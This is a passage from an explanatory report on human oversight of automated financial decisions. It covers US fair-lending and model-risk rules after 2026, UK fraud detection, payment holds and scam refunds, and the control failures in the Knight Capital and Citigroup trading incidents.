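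A cheaper method is to check whether refused applicants later repaid a loan from another lender. Credit reports can show this, but only for people who found another lender, and the other loan may have been smaller or had a different interest rate.

### Disparate impact after the 2026 rule

The federal government has withdrawn much of the legal pressure to search for less discriminatory models. On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a final rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule's effective date was 21 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026). Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) reports that the bureau adopted its November 2025 proposal unchanged,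 although most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it.

*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, says that the deleted text dated from 1977 and that its removal follows a 2025 executive order against disparate-impact liability. The bureau now holds that the Act itself never covered unintentional effects. Greenberg Traurig says it is unclear whether courts will agree, and American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* (2026) predicted lawsuits that could take years.

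Lenders still have reasons to test. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) notes that the Fair Housing Act and state laws on disparate impact remain unchanged. In Massachusetts, for example, the attorney general alleged that Earnest's use of college default rates broke both federal credit law and the state's consumer protection law. Such a claim would now be harder to argue under federal law, but the state claim would not depend on the CFPB's view.

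### The duty to give reasons

Lenders must still give specific reasons when they refuse an application. None of the three major changes that Husch Blackwell lists in the new rule concerns this duty. The reasons help applicants correct mistakes that an audit of group averages would miss. If a letter mentions a missed payment that never happened, for example, the applicant can dispute it. The New York State Department of Financial Services cites a federal finding that 5% of consumers had credit reports with errors serious enough to raise their borrowing costs.

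This works only if the stated reasons for refusal are true. At Earnest, employees chose reasons from a menu that did not include all the educational factors the models used. When the real reason was missing, they picked another. The company later used a model to generate reasons. The model sometimes failed to produce a specific one and passed the case to an employee, who couldn't see why the application had failed either. An auditor can detect false reasons by changing the stated factor in a sample of refused applications and checking whether the score improves.

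The duty covers refusals, but it does not require a lender to explain why it approved someone for a low limit. The Apple Card complaints exposed this gap.

### US guidance on model risk

From 2011, American banks managed errors in their models under joint supervisory guidance, which the Federal Reserve called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance covers how banks develop, validate and monitor models, including those they buy from vendors, and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

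The guidance also explicitly excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The guidance still covers a conventional machine-learning model that predicts default, but not a language model that reads an application and recommends a decision. Simple fixed rules also fall outside its definition of a model, so it would not cover a bank's rule that refused applicants by immigration status, as Earnest's did. The regulators plan to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI, including agents.

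Even where the guidance applies, it is not binding. The bulletin states that regulators will not criticise a bank for not following it. By contrast, the EU AI Act's oversight requirements for credit scoring will be legally binding.

The regulators also withdrew their 1997 guidance on credit scoring. Relman Colfax had cited the guidance in the Upstart dispute because it supported replacing a variable with one that predicts comparably well and discriminates less. Banks can still make such replacements, but they now have less federal guidance on when they should.

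## Blocking or holding suspicious payments

Banks use software to judge payments as customers make them, because by the time a bank discovers a fraudulent transfer, the thief may have moved the money on. A lender, by contrast, can reopen a loan refusal months later. If a payment looks suspicious, the bank can warn the customer, hold the payment while an employee investigates, or refuse it. The UK is a good example of this kind of intervention because in October 2024 it gave banks more time to hold suspicious payments and required them to refund many scam victims.

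### How software scores a payment

*Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a system for card payments based on one in daily use. When a customer pays online, a server checks the card's status, balance and spending limit, and must respond within a few milliseconds. Simple rules then refuse clearly suspicious payments, such as purchases from an unsecured website. The rules are fast because they use only the information in the payment request. Investigators write them narrowly so that they block few honest customers.

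A statistical model then compares the payment with summaries of the cardholder's past payments, such as their average spending, the number of purchases that day and the location of the last one. Card companies often compute these summaries in advance to save time, so the model only has to combine them with the details of the new payment to estimate the probability of fraud. A £400 purchase might score low for a frequent traveller but high for someone who paid for lunch on another continent half an hour earlier.

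In this system, the model scores payments only after the company has authorised them. An alert therefore comes too late to stop the first fraudulent purchase, but investigators can block the card before the next one. Banks can also score payments before releasing them. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) reports that one British bank said it runs 33 AI models on payments as it processes them, to pick out those that staff should discuss with customers.

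### Choosing a response

A bank needs at least two thresholds to turn a score into a decision. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) analyses a scheme in which the bank approves payments that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the higher one and sends the rest to an analyst. Many banks also show the customer a warning or ask a few questions before accepting a payment.

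The right response depends on the amount as well as the score. Suppose a customer wants to send £2,000, and the probability of fraud is q. A warning costs the bank £1 in annoyed customers and stops 20% of frauds. A hold costs £15 and stops 70%. A refusal stops every fraud but costs £200 if the payment was honest. With these hypothetical figures, the bank would choose as follows:

| Response | Expected cost | Cheapest if q is |
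|---|---|---|
| Let the payment pass | £2,000 × q | Below 0.25% |
| Warn the customer | £1 + £1,600 × q | 0.25% to 1.4% |
| Hold it for an analyst | £15 + £600 × q | 1.4% to 23% |
| Refuse it | £200 × (1 − q) | Above 23% |

At a 10% probability of fraud, the bank should hold this payment. If the customer were sending only £100, a warning would be cheaper, because the possible loss would not justify the analyst's time.

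### How many alerts people can check

Fraud is so rare that even a good model raises mostly false alarms. Suppose customers make a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. A model that catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 1% of the honest payments raises 900 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones. About 8% of the 10,890 alerts are correct. Analysts who spend five minutes on each alert would need over 900 hours to review them all.

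This percentage is the alert precision. If p is the share of payments that are fraudulent, s the share of frauds the model catches and f the share of honest payments it flags, then

precision = (p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

Because p is tiny, precision depends heavily on f. For half the alerts to be correct in this example, the model could flag only about 1 in 1,100 honest payments. The card data that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues studied contained about 0.2% fraud, twice the share assumed here, so alerts on that data would be somewhat more precise.

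The bank can reduce the workload by raising the threshold, but it will then miss more fraud. The table shows how this might look for the same million payments:

| Threshold | Frauds caught | Honest payments flagged | Alerts that are fraud | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 999 | 41% | 142 hours |
| Medium | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 908 hours |
| Low | 970 | 49,950 | 2% | 4,243 hours |

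Moving from the high threshold to the medium one catches 200 more frauds, and each takes about four extra hours of work. Moving from medium to low catches only 70 more, and each takes nearly 48 hours. If an analyst costs £30 an hour and the average fraud is £1,000, only the first change is worth making, even before counting the 40,000 additional honest customers the second would disturb.

Many banks instead have to start from the number of alerts their staff can check. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore judge a model by how many frauds are among the cases it ranks as most suspicious. If investigators can check 100 cards a day and 40 of them are compromised, the precision is 40%. If 50 cards in total were compromised that day, the model found 80% of them. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues also warn that investigators may ignore alerts after too many false alarms, much as pump users do.

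### Why a hold differs from a refusal

A bank has to hold a suspicious payment to give an analyst time to reach the customer before the money arrives. Most British bank transfers that customers initiate go through Faster Payments, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), and this network works in close to real time.

Recovering the money afterwards is much harder. Frontier Economics found that the banks receiving stolen money returned only 16% of the value victims claimed, and nothing in 72% of cases. Thieves move the money into a mule account, which belongs to an accomplice or to someone who doesn't realise they are helping criminals, and often then into a second.

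The analyst can also use the time to learn something that the software doesn't know. For card fraud, one question is often enough, because cardholders usually know whether they made a purchase. It isn't enough in an authorised push payment (APP) scam, in which a criminal tricks the customer into sending the money. The customer did make the payment and may believe that it is going to a builder or an investment fund. (If an AI agent started the payment, the customer may not even know about it.)

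The analyst therefore has to persuade the customer to reconsider, which can take much longer than five minutes. Frontier Economics reports that some banks have created specialist teams for these conversations. Refusing the payment also keeps the money in the account, but the customer can try again through another bank if they still believe the scammer.

A bank that holds payments still needs enough analysts to check them. If the million payments above arrive every day, it needs about 130 people, each checking alerts for seven hours a day. With only 100, the queue would grow by about 2,500 alerts a day, and after four days nearly 10,000 customers would be waiting. The bank would then have to raise its threshold, hire more staff or release payments unchecked.

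### The UK's rules on delaying payments

British banks ordinarily have to credit a payment by the end of the business day after they receive the order, according to the Regulatory Policy Committee's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 impact assessment*. Since 30 October 2024, they have been able to take longer over suspicious ones. HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) set these conditions for sterling transfers within the UK:

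- The bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer, and must establish them by the end of the next business day.
- It may use the delay only to contact the payer or another relevant party and decide whether to make the payment.
- The delay must be no longer than necessary and must end by the close of the fourth business day after the bank received the order.
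- By the end of the next business day at the latest, the bank must tell the payer about the delay, the reasons for it and anything the payer needs to do, unless telling them would be unlawful.
- The bank must cover any charges or interest that the customer owes because of the delay, even if it never makes the payment.

If a customer orders a transfer on a Thursday, the bank has until the end of Friday to find grounds for suspicion. If it finds them, it can hold the money until the end of the following Wednesday. EMM Legal's *The new Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 gives banks more time* reports that the minister who announced the draft rules said the extra time would help banks "break the fraudster's spell".

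The regulations don't set a probability of fraud that counts as "reasonable grounds". In the earlier example, a hold was the cheapest response to a £2,000 payment with a 2% probability of fraud, but a customer could fairly ask whether 2% is enough to justify suspicion. The bank would have a stronger case if an analyst had reviewed the payment and found a specific reason for concern, such as a new payee whose account had received several reported scam payments. Analysts can do this check quickly for some alerts, before the bank decides which payments need a longer delay.

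The duty to cover charges and interest makes long holds more expensive for the bank, but it doesn't cover every harm. If a delayed deposit causes a house purchase to fall through, the customer's main loss isn't a charge or interest.

### Refunds for scam victims

The UK's refund rules give banks a strong reason to stop scams. Members of a voluntary code that began in 2019 refunded 68% of their customers' APP losses in 2023. According to Frontier Economics, banks outside the code refunded only 17%, excluding TSB, which had its own guarantee. Refunds became mandatory for Faster Payments on 7 October 2024, and the Bank of England introduced similar rules for CHAPS, a system for large transfers.

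Writing for the consumer group Which?, Ramsey explains the refund terms in *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. Banks must normally refund a victim within five business days, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, so a bank that lets criminals open accounts also pays. Banks can deduct an excess of up to £100 unless the customer is vulnerable. They can also reject a claim if the customer was complicit or particularly careless. The rules exclude card payments, international transfers and cryptocurrency transactions.

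These rules change which payments are worth holding. In the earlier example, a hold became cheaper than a warning at a 1.4% probability of fraud, if one counts the whole loss. For a bank that expected to refund only 17% of the loss, the threshold would be about 8%. The change should therefore matter most to banks that used to refund little. Frontier Economics found some evidence of this. Since April 2023, 6 of 12 firms outside the voluntary code had introduced or changed payment delays, compared with 2 of 11 members. The sample is small, and the researchers classified the firms' written answers themselves.

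In the first 18 months, to the end of March 2026, banks refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible scams, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). Customers made about 438,300 claims, of which 301,500 were eligible. Banks closed 82% of claims within five business days and rejected 3% because the customer had not taken enough care. The 88% would be higher if the calculation excluded losses above the cap and below the excess, which banks don't have to refund.

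Refunds rose from £27.6 million in the last quarter of 2024 to £61.1 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*. They reached £72.6 million in the first quarter of 2026. The early figures were probably low partly because many victims of the newly covered scams had not yet claimed.

### Has fraud fallen?

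Two sets of figures seem to conflict. Frontier Economics, which the regulator commissioned to evaluate the policy, estimates that APP losses fell by £73 million a year, or 21%, compared with April to December 2023. For every £1 million that customers sent through Faster Payments, the loss fell from £181 to £116. But the banks' trade body, UK Finance, reported that APP fraud rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million.

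The main reason is that UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the customer sends the money. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months or more to report them, so many of the losses in the 2025 figures probably date from before the refund rules.

Frontier Economics' method is better for judging whether banks prevented more fraud after October 2024, but it counts only losses that victims reported within six months. The researchers set this limit to compare periods fairly, and it covered about 80% of the value in the 2023 data. If criminals switched to scams that take longer to discover, measured losses would fall even if the total stayed the same. UK Finance says investment and romance scams, which victims are often slow to recognise, are increasing significantly, according to LBC's *APP fraud losses have fallen by an estimated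 £73m per year*.

Some fraud may also have shifted to international scams, which the refund rules don't cover. Frontier Economics estimates that APP scams over Faster Payments fell by about 34,800 a year, while international scams against consumers rose by about 8,700. The evaluation can't show how much of the fall came from holds, because banks improved their models, warnings and checks on new accounts during the same period.

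### Wrongly stopped payments and frozen accounts

Nobody knows how many legitimate payments British banks delay. Frontier Economics asked, but the banks didn't provide comparable data on how many payments they hold or how many of those are legitimate. Banks said in interviews that they had added warnings, questions, delays and freezes, mainly for riskier payments such as those to cryptocurrency exchanges. One firm said it held more payments at first but now resolves them faster and stops fewer legitimate ones.

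The Financial Ombudsman Service, which handles disputes between customers and banks, reported relatively few complaints about payment delays. Some customers who complained to their bank later appreciated the intervention. The low number of complaints suggests that long or costly delays were uncommon, but complaints, like appeals against insurance denials, are a poor measure of the number of mistakes.

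Delays can do more damage to businesses, whose payments are usually larger, than to individuals. One bank told Frontier Economics that delays can disrupt payrolls, supply chains and property purchases. A hold of four business days could leave a small company's staff without wages.

Freezing an account can be worse than holding a payment, because the customer may lose access to all the money in it. Banks freeze accounts they suspect of receiving stolen money, and some of the owners may not know the money was stolen. A consumer organisation described how such restrictions harmed a customer with very limited mobility who relied on online banking. Another customer lost access to online banking after a £13 payment, though Frontier Economics cautions that this case may have been isolated.

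The four-day limit applies to delayed payments, not to frozen accounts. Frontier Economics concludes that the risk of honest customers losing banking services is limited, but it relies partly on large banks' assurances that their controls were already adequate. The regulator plans to consult on changes to the refund policy in December 2026, according to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026). It could then require banks to report how many payments they hold, for how long, and how many they release. Banks need these figures anyway to set sensible thresholds.

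### Late and skewed labels

Fraud models learn from past payments labelled fraudulent or honest. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues distinguish two sources of these labels. Investigators who check an alert call the cardholder and can label the payment soon afterwards. Nobody checks the great majority of payments, so the company waits for the cardholder to dispute them. If a month or so passes without a dispute, it assumes that the payment was honest.

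The delay can be long even for card fraud. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) reports that in one working system, the company blocked only 1% of compromised cards within an hour of the first fraud, 30% within a day, and most within a week to ten days. Payment notifications can help. In the survey *Detection and Impact of Debit/Credit Card Fraud* (2024), victims noticed 37 of 53 frauds within an hour when a notification alerted them, compared with 29 of 75 when they found the fraud on a statement.

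Fraudsters can exploit this gap between a payment and its label. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls it the blind period and notes that fraudsters change their methods while keeping their payments statistically similar to legitimate ones. A bank that monitors only the model's inputs may therefore see nothing unusual until customers start to complain.

The bank could avoid the delay by training its model only on alerts that investigators have checked, but this would skew the model. Investigators check the payments that the current model scores as most suspicious, so the new model would learn to tell fraud from honest payments within that group but learn little about ordinary payments or new kinds of fraud that the old model missed. For example, criminals might start making £15 purchases at a fake parking website. If the model gives these payments low scores, nobody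 checks them, and the checked alerts contain no examples of them. If cardholders don't notice the charges either, the bank eventually labels them honest.

Dal Pozzolo proposed a remedy in 2015, which the 2017 paper develops further. The company trains one model on investigators' recent findings and another on the older labels for all payments, then combines their estimates:

P = α × P_recent + (1 − α) × P_older

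With α at 0.5, a payment that scores 0.9 on the recent model and 0.4 on the older one gets a combined score of 0.65. Investigators have time only for the highest scores, so a payment usually needs a high score from both models to reach them. In the 2015 experiments, training the models separately worked best. If a company mixes all the labels, the few recent findings have little influence among millions of older payments.

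This makes better use of the available labels but doesn't create labels for the frauds that everyone missed. To get those labels, investigators would have to check some payments that look harmless. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues considered this unrealistic, because every such check takes time away from a more suspicious payment. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) examined which payments investigators should check so that the model learns the most.

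### Random checks on the model's decisions

Deng's 2026 preprint goes further and uses random audits to decide whether the bank may let the model act alone. Staff check a random share of payments, including those the model would approve automatically. The bank then calculates an upper limit for the fraud rate among approved payments and adds an allowance for changes since the audited payments took place:

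upper limit from the audit + (possible change per day × average age of the evidence) ≤ permitted fraud rate

Suppose the bank permits a fraud rate of 0.2% among approved payments. If auditors check 3,000 of them and find no fraud, the upper limit on the fraud rate is about 0.1%, by the same formula as for Utah's prescriptions. The bank assumes that the rate could rise by 0.002 percentage points a day, so it adds that amount for each day of the evidence's average age. If the evidence is 30 days old on average, the total is 0.16%, and the model may continue to approve such payments alone. If it is 60 days old, the total is 0.22%, and the payments have to go to analysts until newer labels arrive. Deng's method requires larger samples than this example, because it tests many thresholds repeatedly and must allow for chance results.

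The bank itself has to choose the allowance for change. Deng proves that no audit of past payments can guarantee the current fraud rate without an assumption about how quickly fraud changes. A bank that underestimates this speed will trust its model for too long.

The method also requires a lot of human review. Deng tested it with simulated audits on three public datasets, assuming that fraud did not change over time. On the first dataset, the model could decide 84.4% of cases alone, but people still had to review 24.1% of all cases, including the audits. On the other two, they had to review 46.0% and 43.1%. At five minutes per payment, reviewing even 24.1% of a million payments would take about 20,000 hours, compared with about 900 hours for the alerts in the earlier example.

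A bank could use a much smaller random sample to look for missed fraud, but not to guarantee a low fraud rate. In the earlier example, the model missed 100 frauds among 989,110 unflagged payments, so investigators would have to check nearly 10,000 at random to find one on average. They would find more by concentrating on payments just below the alert threshold. If half of the missed frauds were among the 20,000 most suspicious unflagged payments, a random 1,000 of these would contain two or three frauds and take 83 hours to check. The bank would also need to check a few of the lowest-scoring payments, because the model may give a new kind of fraud a low score.

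Holds also provide labels. When an analyst investigates a held payment and finds it legitimate, the bank learns that its model made a mistake. If the bank refuses the payment instead, it may never find out, just as a lender doesn't learn whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

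## Trading systems: Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022

British banks can hold a suspicious transfer for days, but a share trade takes effect in a fraction of a second, and the firm usually can't reverse it. Trading firms therefore rely mainly on limits applied before an order leaves the firm. In 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes because its software kept filling orders that were already complete. In 2022, a Citigroup trader in London typed a number into the wrong field, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake.

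Knight's software followed fixed rules, and Citigroup's divided up an order that a person had entered, so neither system was AI in today's sense. The cases are useful because regulators published an unusually complete record of which controls existed, which ones worked and how staff responded to warnings. Most of these controls check the order itself, so they would work the same way if an AI had produced it.

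### The old code on Knight's eighth server

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, investigated the failure. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight used a program called SMARS to send orders to exchanges. SMARS split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. For a customer who wanted 1,000 shares, it might send ten child orders for 100 shares each. SMARS needed a counter so that it would stop sending child orders once the purchases added up to 1,000.

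Knight stopped using Power Peg, a SMARS function, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, if anything activated Power Peg, it would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a new New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. Its developers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight began installing the new code in stages on 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

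### Forty-five minutes on 1 August 2012

The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 a.m., when a Knight system began sending automated emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of employees before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The SEC concluded that including them in Knight's monitoring could have prevented the failure.

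When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders without stopping. While processing 212 customer orders, SMARS sent millions of orders and completed over 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. The trades involved 397 million shares, an average of nearly 1.9 million per customer order.

Another part of Knight's software recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to SMARS. The unwanted shares went into an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop any orders.

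Senior staff noticed the growing positions at the opening. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

Knight's technicians then looked for the fault while the system continued to trade. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working and returned to the previous version, which is often a sensible response to a faulty update. The previous version contained the fault, so Power Peg now ran on those servers too and the problem grew worse. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

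By the time Knight stopped the orders, it held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 other companies, and would have to buy them back. Knight lost about $10 million for each minute of trading. The orders also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%.

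### Why Knight's own reviews missed the danger

Knight had been subject to the SEC's market access rule since July 2011. The rule requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

Knight carried out such reviews and concluded that it complied. Its staff mainly listed the existing controls and checked that they worked as intended. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned, so they did not notice that it lacked the necessary controls. An audit based on a list of existing safeguards is poorly suited to finding missing ones. The reviewers would have done better to start with possible failures, such as a server sending the same order repeatedly, and ask what would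 stop each one.

Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it accidentally used test data to generate real price quotes and lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed the system responsible but didn't consider whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

Knight agreed in 2013 to pay a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, so the loss gave other firms a much stronger reason to improve their controls.

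### Citigroup's $444 billion typing error

A Citigroup trader made the original error, and the bank's software turned it into hundreds of orders. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain. The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of the risk from a client's order. A tool that traders could use to prepare such sales was unavailable, so the trader entered this one directly into the order system.

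The system accepted either a dollar value or a number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units, each worth about $7,700. This created a basket of orders in 349 stocks totaling $444 billion, over 7,600 times the intended amount.

The trader checked the basket's value before continuing, but a second fault hid the mistake. The field the trader looked at should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. Because the price data were missing, the system used −1 as the price and displayed −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and accepted the displayed figure. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

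| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:48 | The desk that monitors internal orders hands over to another desk because of staff leave |
| 08:54 | The trader enters the basket |
| 08:56 | The trader dismisses a list of warnings and confirms the sale |
| 08:56:40 | The trading algorithm starts to receive the orders; 284 alerts appear within six seconds |
| 09:07 | The trader notices an unexpected position on a risk screen |
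| 09:10:30 | The trader cancels the orders after several attempts |
| 09:31 | A second monitoring team emails the desk covering for the first |
| About 13:30 | The second team follows up because it has received no reply |

Citigroup's controls stopped most of the basket at different stages:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
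| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after the algorithm started trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Active until the trader cancelled them | 42 | $24.6 billion |

By 09:10:30, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader intended. Unlike Knight's software, Citigroup's algorithm was designed to spread the sale over the whole day, which prevented much greater damage.

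One index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA says only that the fall coincided with the error, so the index figure alone doesn't show how much of it Citigroup caused. The bank lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27,766,200, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the safety of British banks, fined it £33,880,000. The PRA's fine was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024).

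### The hard block that was missing

Citigroup's hard blocks applied to each stock separately, stopping any order worth more than $2 billion or involving more than 200 million shares. The average order in the mistaken basket was worth about $1.3 billion, so most orders passed. The dollar limit was about 12,000 times the average order in the intended basket, which would have been worth about $166,000.

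The London desk had no hard block on the total value of a basket. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The same limit in London would have stopped all 349 orders before any shares were sold. The FCA found that another existing hard block would also have done so. That block stopped orders above 95% of a stock's average daily trading volume, but Citigroup did not apply it to orders that went through this algorithm.

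Within two weeks, the bank added both blocks in London and reduced the limit for a single stock from $2 billion to $250 million. The lower limit alone would not have been enough, because a basket of 349 orders worth $200 million each would pass it and total nearly $70 billion. A firm therefore needs to limit the total value of a basket as well as the value of each order.

### Why 711 warnings failed

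The trader saw a single pop-up containing 711 warnings. According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft warnings. The window displayed 18 lines at a time, and the trader could dismiss all the soft warnings with one click without scrolling. At three seconds per line, reading all 711 would have taken more than half an hour.

The most useful warning was at the bottom. It should have reported that the basket exceeded $100 million in total, but it stated that the system couldn't calculate the total because market data were missing. A safer system would block a basket when its total is missing, since nobody can check that total against the limit.

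A final confirmation window then showed the correct value of the remaining orders, $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". This was careless, but Citigroup had made such a mistake likely. After a smaller incident in 2020, a trader told the bank that these pop-ups appeared frequently because of problems with data and price limits. Alarm fatigue, which also occurs with insulin pumps, may partly explain why the trader in 2022 clicked "OK". Internal auditors had also reported in 2020 that nobody monitored whether traders had good reasons to override soft warnings.

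The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) now recommends a soft warning that takes more effort to dismiss. Its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) suggests, for example, that traders enter the order details again. If Citigroup had asked the trader to retype the number of units, the trader might have entered 58 million again. But asking for the dollar value would probably have exposed the mistake, because $58 million would not have matched $196 billion.

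ESMA also recommends alerting the staff who monitor trading when several soft warnings appear at once. At Citigroup, though, staff received many alerts and didn't act on them.

### Alerts that nobody acted on

Two teams were supposed to monitor the bank's trading in real time. The first was short-staffed, with one position unfilled for a year, and had handed its monitoring over to a desk that normally served outside clients. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders, and then notices that orders had been suspended. The monitoring program showed that the large orders came from a single trader.

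When share prices fell, clients called the desk to ask why. Its staff phoned other trading desks and searched the news, but didn't connect the fall with the alerts on their own system. They learned of Citigroup's role from a senior manager after the trader had cancelled the orders.

The second team's monitoring program filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts it should have shown, according to the PRA. The team therefore missed most of the problem, and it sent its email 20 minutes after the cancellation.

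The trader found the mistake partly by luck. The PRA reports that the trader had opened the risk screen to check whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade correctly. The bank's computers had detected the large orders within seconds, but nobody stopped them for almost 14 minutes. Citigroup sold about $100 million of shares a minute on average, so if the monitoring desk had cancelled the orders after two minutes, the bank would have sold roughly $200 million instead of $1.4 billion. Faster software would have made little difference, because nearly all the delay came after the alerts.

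### Controls that weaken unnoticed

Some of Citigroup's safeguards had weakened over time. One control suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved too far since the order arrived. The bank raised this threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile and a 5% limit would probably have interrupted many legitimate orders. Nobody reviewed the threshold again until after the 2022 error, when the bank returned it to 5%. At 15%, the control suspended only eight of the mistaken orders. A temporary limit should have an expiry date, so that someone has to justify keeping it.

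Between January 2020 and February 2021, traders at Citigroup also made about 985 changes to the maximum size in a system that quotes prices to clients. They raised the limit 31 times. The traders didn't know that all these changes required a committee's approval, and they made them without it.

A software change can remove a control by accident. In January 2021, Citigroup switched off a check on parent orders because another program already performed it. A bug also disabled the control that detected duplicate child orders. In May, the bank's software began sending about 600 orders a second for one stock. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and Citigroup's staff stopped the orders by 14:45, after the software had generated 1,066,493. Generating that many at that rate would take about half an hour, so the software had probably been sending orders for over ten minutes before the exchange noticed.

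The bank's risk teams saw nothing, because a disabled control sends no alerts and so looks the same as one that has found no problems. A firm can tell the two apart by regularly sending a deliberately faulty order through a test copy of the system and checking that the control blocks it.

### Which limits would have stopped each failure

Knight could have stopped its losses early by comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. If a customer wants 100 shares and the software has already bought 100, the next child order must be a mistake. ESMA now expects firms in the EU to check both the parent order and the running total of its child orders to prevent such loops. This check wouldn't have helped Citigroup, because its child orders correctly followed parent orders that were themselves wrong.

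A capital limit for the whole firm would have stopped Knight's erroneous trading even if no one had foreseen its cause. Knight's unwanted positions, purchases and sales combined, reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $148 million a minute. At that average pace, they would have passed the account's existing $2 million limit in about one second, and a firm-wide limit of $500 million would have stopped the orders after about three and a half minutes. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $35 million instead of $460 million.

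The limit should count orders that the firm has sent but that have not yet been filled. Otherwise, software could send billions of dollars of orders before the first trades appear in the firm's accounts. Knight's position limits did not count such orders.

| Control | Knight | Citigroup |
|---|---|---|
| Running total of child orders | Would have stopped the excess orders almost immediately | No effect |
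| Hard block on the value of a basket | No effect, because the customers' orders were small | Would have stopped every order |
| Firm-wide limit that blocks orders | Would have stopped trading within seconds or minutes | Would have stopped the basket if the limit counted uncompleted orders |
| Kill switch | Depended on how soon staff used it | Depended on how soon staff used it |
| Exchange circuit breaker | Could have paused some stocks | Could have paused the worst-affected stocks |

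No single limit on order size would have been enough for both firms, because Knight's software sent too many small orders and Citigroup's received a few hundred enormous ones. EU rules therefore require several types of hard block, which traders may not override on their own. ESMA lists limits on price, value, volume, the number of messages and how often a strategy may repeat automatically. Soft warnings are optional, though ESMA strongly recommends them.

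### Kill switches and circuit breakers

EU law also requires firms that trade by algorithm to monitor their trading in real time and to have a kill switch that immediately cancels all uncompleted orders, according to the FCA's summary. A kill switch limits the damage only if staff know when to use it. Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel a single basket. At Knight, cancelling the existing orders wouldn't have been enough, because SMARS would have kept sending new ones, so staff also had to be able to disconnect it from the exchanges.

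A firm can set the switch to trigger automatically when losses or positions reach a limit. Knight had done this for some of one trading group's strategies but not for SMARS. An automatic switch can stop orders before people have found the cause. But a firm's switch stops only that firm's orders, unlike a market-wide switch for AI agents.

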